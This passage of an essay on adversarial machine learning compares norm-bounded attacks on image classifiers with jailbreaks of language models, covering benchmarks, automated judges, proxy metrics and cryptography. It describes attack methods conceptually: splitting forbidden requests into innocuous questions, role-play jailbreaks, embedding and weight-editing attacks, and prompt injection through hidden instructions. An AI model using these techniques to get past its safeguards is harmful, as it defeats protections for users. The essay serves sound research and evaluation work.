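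Those features can also help in transfer learning, where developers adapt a network trained on one large dataset to a new task, often by retraining only its last layer. Adversarially trained networks can be better starting points than ordinary ones even when they are less accurate on the original dataset. Croce and colleagues list transfer learning as an application of lp robustness, along with interpretability, better ordinary generalisation and more stable training of image generators. They add that other researchers have used networks from RobustBench to build measures of perceptual distance. Norm-ball research may therefore help produce the better distances that its critics wanted.

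These benefits do not depend on a realistic attacker, so they satisfy the demand for a motive other than security. But they are weak evidence of robustness to other attacks, since a network can have readable gradients and still misclassify a picture with coloured polygons on it.

### A contest with no norm limit

ImageNet-UA limits attackers to a fixed list of distortions. In September 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed a contest that would have let attackers submit any clear picture of a bird or a bicycle. They chose a task that people find easy and that standard classifiers could already do on ordinary photographs, so that any failure would be hard to excuse.

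The contest's rules were meant to keep the images clear. At least three people would judge each image, and they had to agree that it definitely showed one of the two objects and definitely not the other. The object had to be real, fill at least half of the image, and be completely visible, so a bird behind a branch or a drawing of a bicycle would not count. These restrictions made the contest less realistic than its lack of a norm limit suggests.

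A defender who thought a winning attack image was ambiguous could appeal to a review board of researchers, who could ask more people or decide for themselves. Attackers could appeal only in exceptional cases, because they could usually upload a similar image instead. Before awarding the main prize, the board would re-examine every attack image that the judges had rejected.

Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to last 90 days, and the other half to attackers. The 90 days would begin only once a defence had been "staked", meaning that a small reward was offered for breaking it. The board would stake promising defences, or a team could put up the money itself and get it back if nobody broke its defence. The organisers planned to publish the attacks every week, and each new defence would have to withstand all earlier attacks.

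The contest was to open only after defenders had conclusively beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up. Two of these changed pixels without using the network's gradients, and the third tried rotations and shifts. Brown and colleagues showed that a fixed test like this could be gamed with a few lines of code that added faint noise to the image and rounded the output to 0 or 1. This stopped both pixel attacks without solving the underlying problem.

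The contest seems never to have got past the warm-up, and no defence appears to have won the main prize. This may be because defences were too weak, judging was too expensive, or researchers preferred benchmarks that their papers already used. The rules also made partial progress hard to measure. A single picture was enough to break any defence, so a paper could not report a two-point improvement, although the organisers said that they might award smaller prizes to defences that lasted less than 90 days.

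What happened to the contest is therefore good evidence that an open-ended benchmark is harder to run than a leaderboard, but not that realistic benchmarks can't work. ImageNet-UA required much less work because people checked only a sample of images from each type of distortion, instead of every attack image. However, it doesn't let attackers invent new attacks.

### No transfer, partial transfer and its price

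Papers on this subject often conflate three results: that robustness does not carry over, that some of it does, and that it does but clean accuracy falls. The table separates them using the break-even share. When more than this share of inputs is attacked, the robust network makes fewer mistakes overall than the ordinary one. Each row assumes that attackers use only the attacks named in it.

| Network and training | Tested against | Gain under attack | Clean accuracy lost | Break-even share |
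|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l∞ | l1 | −0.3 points | 0.3 points | None |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | l1 | 16.4 | 3.7 | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, l1 | l∞ | 53.4 | 4.9 | 8% |
| ResNet-50, l∞ of 4/255 | ImageNet-UA | 6.3 | 12.2 | 66% |
| ConvNeXt-base, l∞ of 4/255 | ImageNet-UA | 12.6 | 7.7 | 38% |

The MNIST network's robustness did not transfer to other attacks, but its defence relied on a trick that works because most MNIST pixels are black or white. On CIFAR-10, robustness transferred partially. Training against l1 attacks gave most of the l∞ robustness that direct training would have given, while training against l∞ attacks gave only about a quarter of the l1 robustness.

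On ImageNet, robustness carried over, but the ResNet-50 lost about twice as much clean accuracy as it gained under attack. This trade would be worthwhile only if attackers supplied at least two-thirds of its inputs. With the same training budget, ConvNeXt-base lost less clean accuracy than the ResNet-50 and gained more under attack, when compared with an ordinary ConvNeXt of about the same size. The loss of clean accuracy that comes with transfer therefore depends on the network as well as on the threat model, and results from older networks can overstate how much loss is necessary.

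## The case for a simplified problem, and what language models add to it

On photographs, robustness inside the norm ball carries over only partly to other attacks. Defenders of the norm ball make three arguments that do not depend on full transfer: robustness inside the ball is necessary for robustness in general, a field should solve simple problems before hard ones, and the ball is a tool for studying networks rather than a model of attackers. Many of the same researchers now study attacks on language models, mostly without any limit on the input, which provides a second case for comparison.

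### A necessary condition, and for whom

Let S(x) be the set of images that an attacker can reach from image x by content-preserving changes, and suppose that the norm ball lies wholly inside it, so that B(x, ε) ⊆ S(x). If a classifier mislabels some image in the ball, that image is also in S(x), so the classifier fails on S(x) too. Over a whole test set,

worst-case accuracy on S ≤ worst-case accuracy on B ≤ clean accuracy.

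Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, call the lp limit a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. This logic is valid, and it is useful because it avoids a search of the larger set of content-preserving changes. An attack that reduces a defence's accuracy to 10% inside the lp ball proves that the defence cannot exceed 10% against that larger set.

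However, the premise that the ball lies inside S can be false. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that about 7% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 no longer matched their labels. A smaller budget would make the premise true, but it would also make the condition easier to meet and less informative.

The converse fails because S contains images outside the ball. For example, the MNIST network from Mądry's group was robust inside its ball, but a line drawn across a digit could fool it. The inequality also doesn't determine which of two models is safer. In tests by Kaufmann's group, ConvNeXt-V2-large had no robustness to l∞ attacks but withstood unforeseen attacks better than an l∞-trained ResNet-50. Which of them is safer depends on which part of S the attackers use.

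For security, the relevant set is A(x), the inputs that a particular attacker is able and willing to submit. This set may not contain the whole ball. In the ballot studies, for example, the attacker can use only changes that survive printing and scanning. Under one l∞ attack, ResNet-20 misclassified every digital image but classified all the printed versions correctly.

Other attackers can make small changes but have easier options. Suppose that 95 of 100 images have an error inside the ball, and 98 have an error the attacker can reach with visible changes. A defence that removes every error inside the ball still leaves those 98 images vulnerable, so it protects at most two. A perfect defence would have to remove the errors inside the ball, but removing only those does little good against these attackers.

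Accuracy within the norm ball is necessary for general robustness, but so is accuracy under small rotations, under two-pixel crops, and on the unmodified image, since all of these preserve the content. The norm ball differs mainly in being easy to search. The necessity argument therefore supports using it as a quick way to refute claims of general robustness more than it supports training models to score well on it.

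### Whether the small problem lies on the path to the large one

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, given to researchers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), Carlini (2024) argued for working on simple problems first. Carlini said that nobody will attack a system by making it label a cat as guacamole, but a classifier that makes this mistake has a fault that probably affects all machine learning. After more than 9,000 papers in ten years, the field had made little progress on a task that any five-year-old can do. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off well below the figure of about 90% that the trend in 2020 had seemed to predict for 2024. Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini, conclude that without progress on "carefully scoped, formal problems" there is little hope for vaguer ones.

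This reasoning mixes the claim that failure on the small problem suggests failure on the large one with the claim that solving the small problem would help solve the large one.

Failure on the small problem implies failure on the large one when the small problem is a special case of the large one under the same conditions. For example, a model that is robust to all content-preserving changes must also be robust within a small enough ball. This implication is weaker for language models. A chatbot that must never explain how to build a bomb does not have to label every altered cat correctly. It can refuse to answer, and its operator can watch for suspicious users and ban them. But chatbots that accept pictures face the pixel problem directly, since attacks that change pixel values by at most 8/255 also work on models that answer questions about photographs.

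The standard rules may also make the small problem harder than the practical one. They give the attacker full access to the model and allow changes to any pixel, and Carlini concedes that this may have been too hard a problem to choose. A system with secret weights and a limit on queries might be secure enough even if the white-box problem stays unsolved. Carlini told the audience "you're going to lose" if a safety problem contains adversarial examples as a special case, and advised choosing problems that do not.

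Fort (2024), in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, draws the opposite lesson. In both vision and alignment, developers try to give a machine a function that people know implicitly but cannot write down, such as what a picture shows or what people value. The machine agrees with people on almost all ordinary inputs, but a search easily finds inputs where it disagrees, even though these almost never occur by chance. Fort concludes that the vision problem "simply has to be solved along the way". The similarity is real but doesn't establish this conclusion, because similar problems can have different solutions and Fort does not identify a part of alignment that requires a robust image classifier.

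The history of the norm ball gives some evidence on whether solving the small problem would help. Goodfellow said in the 2018 lecture that researchers had hoped for a simple method, perhaps networks that keep a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set. It would do well inside the ball, where they could measure it, and also on points they couldn't measure. Instead, the best results came from optimising the score directly, and those defences did not work outside the ball. Fort similarly complains that adversarial training removes wrong answers one by one and cannot keep up as images get larger and classes more numerous.

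Goodfellow recommended looking for indirect methods because he thought a method not built around one attack was more likely to withstand others. One example was label smoothing, which trains a network to be less than fully certain of the right answer. Another method penalised large class scores, and a third penalised differences between the scores of different images. Later in 2018, Mosbach and colleagues found that these two penalties mostly made gradients harder to follow without making networks robust, so the penalties never provided a test of whether robustness gained indirectly would carry over to other attacks.

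Knowledge of how to test defences has carried over better than the defences themselves. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) says the field's clearest progress is that researchers now know how to evaluate a defence correctly "if you try hard". Many researchers still don't do this. In the 2024 talk, Carlini showed a defence from that year's leading security conference that had 92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its designers' own attack raised accuracy to 100% on a sample of images, which should have warned them that the attack was changing the images in the wrong direction. Carlini reversed the direction by changing one character of code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

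The 2022 slides also contrast the field with cryptography. The public process that chose AES, a standard shared-key cipher, took less than six years, and Carlini calls the cipher "basically perfect". Cryptographers also simplify their problem by studying formal games against very strong attackers, so simplification alone cannot explain why defences for image classifiers did so much worse. A more likely reason is that a cipher has an exact specification, whereas an image classifier has to match human judgements that nobody has managed to specify.

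### A tool for science rather than security

Goodfellow called norm-ball games tools for basic research, "not models of real-world security scenarios", and titled one slide "Real Attacks Will not be in the Norm Ball". If that is their purpose, they don't need a plausible attacker, but researchers do need to learn something from them about networks that also holds outside the ball.

One success is virtual adversarial training, which trains a network on mostly unlabelled images. For each unlabelled image, the trainer finds the small change that most alters the network's output, then penalises the network for that difference. This requires no label because the penalty depends only on how differently the network treats the image and its near copy. Goodfellow reports that the method came first in an exhaustive comparison of methods for learning from partly labelled data. The lecture also suggests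 that adversarial examples could help explain human vision. Fort cites some evidence that images designed to fool networks can also mislead people who see them for only 40 to 60 milliseconds.

In the 2022 talk, Carlini separates three aims that need different evidence: general-purpose robustness, robustness against worst-case attacks, and robustness against practical attacks. A researcher could test general-purpose robustness with fog, blur and unusual photographs. Assessing worst-case robustness requires the strongest possible attack or a certificate. Assessing practical robustness requires a real system and an account of what an attack on it would require. Norm-ball scores are direct evidence only of worst-case robustness to one kind of change.

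On practical attacks, the slides add "we still have a chance!" and call for more attacks and defences on practical systems. The example is a 2019 defence that watches a series of queries and stops answering when they look like an attack, but Carlini says of it, "I don't believe this defense actually works."

Certified robustness on ImageNet was the result that most surprised Carlini. The slides contrast six years of work on robust networks with "One diffusion model". Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and a classifier that uses randomized smoothing also has to handle noisy images. Diffusion models also supplied the synthetic images behind the best RobustBench scores, so two of the larger advances inside the norm ball came from research on image generation.

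Rando and colleagues propose that researchers state whether each paper aims at real-world security or at scientific understanding, and that readers judge it accordingly. By that standard, a rise in robust accuracy is a weak scientific result unless it explains something. Bartoldson's group raised the CIFAR-10 record by three points, but researchers probably learned more from the group's formulas linking robustness to computing power and its discovery that hundreds of the altered images no longer matched their labels.

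*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks ?*, a forum post about the 2018 criticism, speculates that the field is popular because the work is fun and easy to start, since "one short equation" defines the problem and nobody needs to know anything about an application. Those attractions would draw people to the problem whether or not its answers were informative. Goodfellow had a stricter standard, that any new version of the game should either cover more inputs with known labels or model an actual threat more closely.

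### Language models without a limit on the input

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Developers train chatbots built on such models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets past this training. In February 2025, Rando's group first argued that the move to language models had made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of its four members, Carlini and Tramèr, had spent years breaking defences for image classifiers.

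An altered image has to stay close enough to the original to keep its true label, because swapping a cat for a dog is not an attack. With language models, a bomb recipe is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so a jailbreak has no original to stay close to. Researchers therefore usually drop the limit and let the attacker write anything.

Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it. This is a realistic way to extract dangerous information from a language model with public weights, but it would be pointless against an image classifier, because the attacker could just train it to be wrong. Rando and colleagues point out that testing for these attacks requires searching the space of weights, which often has 1,000 times as many dimensions as the input.

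Without a limit on what an attacker can do, it is unclear what counts as an attack. If someone asks a language model to repeat a harmful passage and it does, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness. Researchers also have no formula for harm, whereas for an image classifier a computer only has to check whether the predicted label C(x′) equals the correct label y.

Searching for attacks is harder too. Text is made of separate tokens, so an attacker cannot change a word by 8/255 as they could a pixel. Automated attacks usually optimize a substitute goal, such as making the reply begin with agreement, and Rando and colleagues describe the search as close to random. They report that human experts still found better attacks than programs. The attacks reported in *Claudini* suggest that AI agents may be changing this. Defenders also can't use the min-max formulation, because they have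 no defined set of attacks to search for the worst one. They can still train against attacks they already know.

Researchers generally use a second language model to judge the results. If a defence filters replies with a model much like the judge, it can score almost perfectly and still let through the harmful replies that the judge misses. A model that refuses every request would also look perfectly safe, so testers need a counterpart to clean accuracy, such as how often the model refuses harmless requests. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a set of testing tools, compares four earlier frameworks and finds that none measured this.

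Carlini estimated that checking a new defence for image classifiers took two days, and doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts more than 400 papers on attacks and more than 200 on defences from 2023 to 2025. It notes that most of the defences have no provable guarantees and that a complete formal account of robustness for text is an open problem.

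### Whether the harder problem is the right one

One of the opposing views that Rando and colleagues describe is that the field is at last working on the right problem. Researchers could have invented a toy version for language models, for example by limiting jailbreaks to a prefix of fixed length, but they mostly chose to study realistic attackers. On this view, the problems were always this hard, and researchers have stopped simplifying them.

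This is a good reply to the critics of 2018, who demanded a plausible attacker. People do try to jailbreak deployed chatbots, and they have no reason to keep their prompts close to some original. But researchers working on a realistic problem can still be unable to tell whether they are making progress. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that most still produce harmful text under determined attack, and that weak evaluation may hide how much has changed.

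Others think language models should be easier to defend, because a developer only has to prevent certain outputs in every context, not get every answer right. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into questions that each look harmless, which makes it hard even to define what the model must never say.

Text also has fewer possible inputs than large images, which Carlini agreed might make defence a lot easier. The size of this advantage depends on the limits placed on the attacker. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, far fewer than the 10^362,500 or so possible 224 × 224 colour images. But the standard toy problem limits the attacker to the norm ball around one CIFAR-10 image, which holds only about 10^3,780 images. An attacker who can write any 1,000-token prompt therefore has more inputs to choose from than one in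 the toy problem.

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) reached a similar diagnosis in the same month as Rando's group. They blame the past decade's poor progress on researchers who optimised target metrics but neglected rigorous, standardised evaluation, and so produced defences that later tests broke. Because they see the problem as poor measurement, they want work on language models to return to objectives simple enough to measure and compare.

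Schwinn and colleagues promised to look back on the field's progress after a year, but they do not appear to have published a retrospective. The nearest thing to it is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), in which a team including Schwinn studied whether automated judges can measure robustness. The team ran five attacks on four openly available models, using 100 harmful requests. They used one automated judge to select replies that seemed harmful, and people then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a plain refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful.

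People rated only 1,437 of these replies harmful, or about 22%. The paper gives 22% as the share of harmless replies, but its counts show that this is the harmful share, which fits its report that ratings became rarer towards the harmful end of the scale. The team then tested four other judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would score 50%. On average, the judges scored only slightly higher.

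The coin-flip result does not mean that judges are wrong about half of all replies. The sample leaves out everything that the first judge had rated safe, including most of the obvious refusals. But reported success rates are made up of replies that a judge has flagged, so errors among them matter a great deal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests a correction:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × share of flagged replies that are truly harmful.

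If a paper reports an 80% success rate and people agree with half of the judge's flags, the corrected rate is 40%. The correction removes false alarms but cannot add successes that the judge missed, and the team did not label the replies that the judge left unflagged.

Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless replies as harmful, and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in N attempts is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 63% for 1,000 attempts and more than 99.99% for 10,000. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request, so it would seem to succeed almost every time against a model that never produced anything harmful.

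A weak attack can only make an image classifier look safer than it is, but a weak judge of a language model's outputs can make the model look safer or less safe. Missed successes lower the judged success rate and false alarms raise it, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true rate.

### Attempts to restore a limit

Some researchers have tried to define something like a perturbation budget for language models. Schwinn and colleagues briefly discuss attacks on a model's internal representations and limits on perplexity.

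Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens, where pₖ is the probability the model gave to token k after reading the earlier ones,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)/T).

If a language model assigns every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. A limit on perplexity excludes the gibberish that many search programs produce. Perplexity is easy to compute, and an attacker under this limit more closely resembles an ordinary user. But the limit does not exclude role-play, persuasion or long conversations, which use fluent language and include some of the most successful jailbreaks. *AdversariaLLM* also includes an automated attack that produces fluent text.

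Perplexity is also an average, so it has a weakness much like that of an l2 budget. If 500 tokens of a prompt have a perplexity of 20 and the other 20 tokens have a perplexity of 10,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 25. A defender can check short stretches separately, but would then reject more of the unusual text that honest users send, such as computer code.

Norm balls on a language model's internal representations bring back more of the mathematics used for images. The model first turns each token into a row of numbers, called an embedding. A researcher with the weights can add a change v to these numbers, require ‖v‖ ≤ ε, and run projected gradient descent as if the prompt were an image. This also makes adversarial training possible again.

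However, most points in such a ball do not correspond to any text. An attacker who can only type cannot exploit a failure at one of those points, so defending against that attacker does not require robustness throughout the ball. Such robustness is also not enough, because a reworded prompt may lie far outside the ball. The threat model is more realistic for a model with public weights, since an attacker can feed it altered embeddings directly. Rando and colleagues count training on altered internal representations among the ad hoc defences, none of which gives quantifiable security.

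An attack that uses only real tokens can still be impossible to type, because the software that splits text into tokens may never produce that sequence. Across 3,000 runs of one attack, the filter in *AdversariaLLM* rejected 2% more candidates for this reason than earlier filters had, and the extra rejections affected 94% of the runs. Correcting this and other token-handling errors raised the attack's success rate by up to 28% on the same model and requests.

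*AdversariaLLM* does not impose a distance limit for typed attacks, because realistic attackers can write almost anything. Instead, it records effort as the number of queries, the time taken and the number of arithmetic operations. It also measures the effort of finding a prompt separately from the effort of sampling many replies to it. This makes comparisons between attacks fairer, but an effort budget does not define a set of inputs on which the model must be safe, since a prompt that took a million queries to find can be reused with a single query.

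*A Coin Flip for Safety* limits the requests rather than the attacker. Its benchmark, ReliableBench, keeps only the harmful behaviours that judges assess more consistently. The norm ball was originally adopted for a similar reason, to keep to inputs whose right answers were known, and the benchmark carries a similar risk. Explicit violence is easier to recognise than subtle propaganda, so a model could improve on the benchmark and remain just as likely to write propaganda.

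None of these limits has become a standard as 8/255 did. The fixed-length prefix that Rando's group mention would be the simplest. A 20-token limit allows 10^100 possible prefixes, far fewer than the images in a CIFAR-10 norm ball but still too many to check one by one. A fixed length would let researchers compare attacks under the same limit, but they would still need a judge to grade the replies.

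### Why the comparison cannot isolate the missing limit

Several other things changed when the field gave up the norm ball for language models, so it is hard to tell which effects came from giving it up.

| | Norm-limited attacks on image classifiers | Jailbreaks of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs allowed | A ball around a test image | Any text, and sometimes changes to the model |
| Required behaviour | The original image's label | No harmful content, whatever the prompt |
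| Checking success | A computer compares two labels | A person or another model judges the reply |
| Searching for attacks | Gradients over continuous values | Mostly trial and error over tokens |
| System tested | Usually a classifier that anyone can download | Often a product that its developer updates without notice |

Research on adversarial examples is also older, with about 9,000 papers written by 2024, while most work on jailbreaks is only a few years old.

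Rando and colleagues also discuss membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a model's training data included a particular text. They do not list bounding the attacker among its difficulties, but it has still become much harder to study, because large training sets contain many near copies of the same text and researchers seldom have a clean set of texts that the model has not seen. Such a problem can therefore lose its clear definition for reasons other than the lack of a limit on the attacker.

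The other is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Success can be easy to check, for instance by seeing whether the model sent an email it shouldn't have, but Rando's group think it is inherently hard to create a standard toy problem for prompt injection, partly because the hidden text can be anything. This is some evidence that the lack of a limit on the attacker's text matters, though the difficulty may also arise because the models use tools, act over many steps and often run on closed systems.

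The 2018 contest to tell birds from bicycles came closest to removing only the norm limit. It kept image classifiers, simple labels and full access to the model, but it seems to have stalled. People had to judge whether each attack image was valid. Jailbreak researchers don't have to check prompts this way, because any prompt is allowed, but they do have to judge the replies. A more controlled test would take one set of language models, requests and human graders, run the same attacks with and without a limit on the prompt, and check whether the defences that did best under the limit also did best without it.

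## When a measurable proxy serves safety

Researchers who propose new limits on jailbreaks are looking for a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. Robust accuracy inside a norm ball is also a proxy. A proxy can serve in at least three roles, and each needs different evidence, so whether robust accuracy is a good proxy depends on its role.

### Three roles and how claims slide between them

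- A stand-in takes the place of the goal. A university that admits students by exam marks treats the marks as a stand-in for ability. This role needs evidence that raising the proxy usually raises the goal.
- A necessary condition can rule candidates out but cannot show that any of them meets the goal. This role needs an argument that anything that meets the goal must also meet the condition.
- A model system is a simple thing that people study to understand a complicated one, like the fruit flies to which Goodfellow compared norm balls. Here the knowledge has to carry over, and the score may not matter.

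One number can serve in all three roles, so researchers can shift their claims from one to another without changing the experiment. Claims about the norm ball shifted this way within about four years. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 paper on the fast gradient sign method meant it as a toy problem, which is a model system. They also credit that paper with using the error rate inside a norm ball to express the idea that changes below a certain size should never alter an image's class, which is a necessary condition. In 2018, they quoted a defence paper that called errors from small changes a "major security concern in real-world applications". Many papers had come to use robust accuracy as a stand-in, offering a lower error rate inside the ball as evidence of better security, and some reported no other measure.

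Reducing the errors that tiny input changes cause makes a classifier more secure only if attackers would have used those errors and cannot easily switch to others. Experiments limited to changes inside the lp ball test neither condition. A classifier with fewer such errors can still seem more secure, because an attacker could have exploited the errors that were removed.

When critics show that robust accuracy is a poor proxy for security, its defenders may reply that it is a necessary condition or that the work was basic science. Either reply may be true, but neither supports a paper's original claim to have made a system more secure. Critics can make the opposite mistake by concluding, from evidence that real attackers ignore norm limits, that people can't learn anything about networks by studying norm balls. Gilmer and colleagues avoided this mistake by inviting researchers to present defences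 against norm-bounded attacks as contributions to machine learning instead of security.

### Whether the score measures the goal

Psychologists often test for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes several kinds of evidence for construct validity. The table applies six of them to robust accuracy, assuming the goal is resistance to real attackers.

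| Kind of validity | What it asks | Robust accuracy inside a norm ball |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look sensible? | Yes. A faint change should not turn a cat into a truck. |
| Content | Does it cover every important part of the goal? | No. It leaves out rotations, crops and stickers. |
| Ecological | Does it resemble the real setting? | Seldom. Ad-blocking comes closest. |
| Predictive | Does it forecast later performance? | Unknown. There are too few recorded attacks to compare with scores. |
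| Convergent | Does it agree with tests of similar things? | Partly. Robustness carries over to some other attacks. |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from tests of other things? | Mostly. An ordinary network can have 87% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. |

Weak discriminant validity is common in other benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) observes that scores on popular benchmarks rise with model size, which suggests that most of them measure the same general ability, and asks whether this is also true of safety benchmarks. Among ordinary networks, robust accuracy is more distinct from general ability, but adversarially trained networks also tend to score higher when they are larger and have more training images. A rise on the leaderboard may therefore partly reflect more computing power.

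Researchers linked the norm ball to their goals in different ways over time, justifying small budgets by the precision of cameras, by whether images keep their labels, and by human perception. They were slow to check these justifications. Mądry's group used a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in 2017, but the most direct test of whether images keep their labels at that budget came from Bartoldson's group seven years later.

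How to interpret results on transfer also depends on the proxy's role. If lp robustness is a stand-in for robustness to other attacks, gains in it need to carry over to those attacks, and on ImageNet most did not. A ResNet-50 that Kaufmann's group trained against l∞ attacks gained only about a fifth as much accuracy against unforeseen attacks as against l∞ ones.

The norm ball was more useful as a model system. Work on small image changes mainly showed that a directed search can find failures that good average performance hides. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes the same pattern in the board game Go. Researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays better than any human. The program won 97% of its games, although its training took less than 14% as much computation as KataGo's. No norm limits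 the moves in Go, and KataGo's developers had built it to beat opponents. The lesson therefore applied well beyond images, but researchers could have learned it from the 2013 finding without ranking defences for a decade.

### When the score rises and the goal does not

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a story about a governor of Delhi who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras.

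Goodhart's law applies to adversarial examples at two levels. First, a classifier is a proxy for human judgement, and an attacker searches for inputs on which the two disagree. Gilmer and colleagues therefore call adversarial robustness an instance of the law. Second, robust accuracy is a proxy for the quality of the classifier, and researchers search for defences that raise it.

A score can rise because the measurement is wrong, as when a defence masks its gradients. Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign they call hardness inversion, in which a defence appears more robust to a stronger attacker than to a weaker one. For instance, a paper might report higher accuracy against white-box attacks than against black-box ones. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so at least one of the attacks must have missed errors. Testing with better attacks solves this problem.

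A robustness score can also be correct while the model becomes less safe. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, which helps attackers who submit unaltered pictures. On MNIST, training with larger perturbation budgets made networks agree with people less often about digits whose meaning had changed. No attack inside the ball, however strong, can reveal either problem. RobustBench therefore addressed the first kind of error well but this one only partly, since it reports clean accuracy but does not rank by it.

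Nobody seems to have said in advance when to give up the norm ball. If the hope in 2014 was that a solution would carry over to other problems, an obvious rule would have been to choose another measure once the best defences failed on those problems. Sharma and Chen reported such a failure on MNIST in 2017, and Gilmer and colleagues argued the next year that better measures were needed. RobustBench opened in 2020 with norm balls as its main threat model. The 2018 bird-and-bicycle contest set a criterion for success but not for when to stop trying.

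A stopping rule can also be too strict. Researchers who abandoned norm balls in 2018 would have missed randomized smoothing on ImageNet and the evidence that robustness carries over better in newer networks. A sensible rule might have ended the use of robust accuracy as a security score but still allowed it in research on networks. No one could have enforced such a rule on a whole field, but it would have made it easier to notice when the role of robust accuracy changed.

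### Why cryptographers' simplified games work better

Cryptographers also study simplified attacks. In a standard game, the attacker submits two messages of equal length, receives an encrypted copy of one, chosen by coin toss, and guesses which it is. In a stricter version, the attacker may also have any other message encrypted and any other encrypted text decrypted. The scheme is secure if no attacker with feasible computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

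Few real eavesdroppers can have texts decrypted on request, and most want to learn much more than the result of a coin toss, so a scheme that is secure in the game also protects against them. Norm-ball researchers instead allow the attacker fewer changes to the input than most real attackers can make, so robustness inside the ball is at best a necessary condition for security.

The standards for success also differ. In slides that credit the computer scientist David Evans, Carlini (2019) compares attack success rates across fields. Cryptographers aim for 2⁻¹²⁸ and call a scheme broken at 2⁻¹²⁷. For computer systems, the target is 2⁻³² and the breaking point is 2⁻²⁰. For machine learning, the figures are 2⁻¹ and 2⁰, so a defence succeeds if attacks fail half the time and is broken if they always work.

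Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use a scale that shows the same gap. A system that succeeds with probability p has

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

nines of reliability, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. The leading CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy of 73.71% is about 0.6 nines, up from 0.25 for the 2018 network. An attack success rate of 2⁻¹²⁸ corresponds to 38.5 nines. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because a cryptographic figure is usually the chance of defeating a randomly chosen secret key, while robust accuracy is a share of test images. They do show how little security a leading score would provide against an attacker who is free to try several images.

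The contrast has limits because a white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, whereas an attacker in cryptography knows the method but not the key. The norm-ball attacker therefore has fewer actions than a real one but often more knowledge, so even a classifier that fails inside the ball may not fail in practice. Gilmer and colleagues quote an earlier warning that a threat model which gives attackers unrealistic knowledge "may be overly pessimistic".

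Cryptographers' games can also leave out things that real attackers do, so an encryption scheme can be secure in its game while the product that contains it is not. People have recovered secret keys by timing a computer as it decrypts messages, and others steal the keys or trick someone into revealing them. Like knocking over a stop sign, these attacks avoid the problem that the defender solved.

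Image researchers could not copy cryptographers and place no limits on attackers, because an image's original label holds only while the changes are small. Limiting attackers to small changes makes the norm ball convenient, but it also makes its attacker too weak. Carlini's 2019 slides compare the field to cryptography before Claude Shannon, who gave secrecy a mathematical definition in the 1940s. By this comparison, researchers first need a better definition of what they are trying to achieve.

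### The case for measuring anyway

Hendrycks and colleagues, whose agenda covers much more than adversarial examples, give simplified problems only brief support. They write that such research "helps drive progress" but advise against focusing too much on any one simplification. They want researchers to study visible attacks and attacks that defenders cannot specify beforehand. Their examples are malware and copyrighted material, which Gilmer and colleagues had also used.

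They also suggest giving attackers less access to the model in some cases. Defenders may have further advantages that the standard rules leave out. For example, a self-driving car could look for disagreements between its several cameras, and a defence could adapt while in use.

The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside drafted in 2022, makes a fuller case. It reasons that metrics drive machine learning, so anyone who wants researchers to work on a neglected problem must give them a way to measure progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly write that good benchmarks attract large communities and make research goals concrete and tractable. *Devising ML Metrics* recommends a test set large enough to detect a 1% improvement, a single headline number, a clear minimum and maximum, and low initial scores. It also advises against having people judge results,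 partly because it is expensive.

The norm ball meets almost all of these conditions. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the standard error of a robust accuracy near 74% is about √(0.74 × 0.26/10,000), or 0.44 percentage points. The score runs from 0% to 100%, ordinary networks score near 0%, and the original labels make human judges unnecessary. The design of the bird-and-bicycle contest went against much of this advice.

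Measurement can also warn people of dangers they would otherwise miss. *Measuring and forecasting risks from AI* gives the example of American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to risky borrowers. By December 2005, well before the 2008 financial crisis, loans issued six months earlier already had unusually many late payments. Lenders were not competing to improve this measure, which may be part of why it stayed informative.

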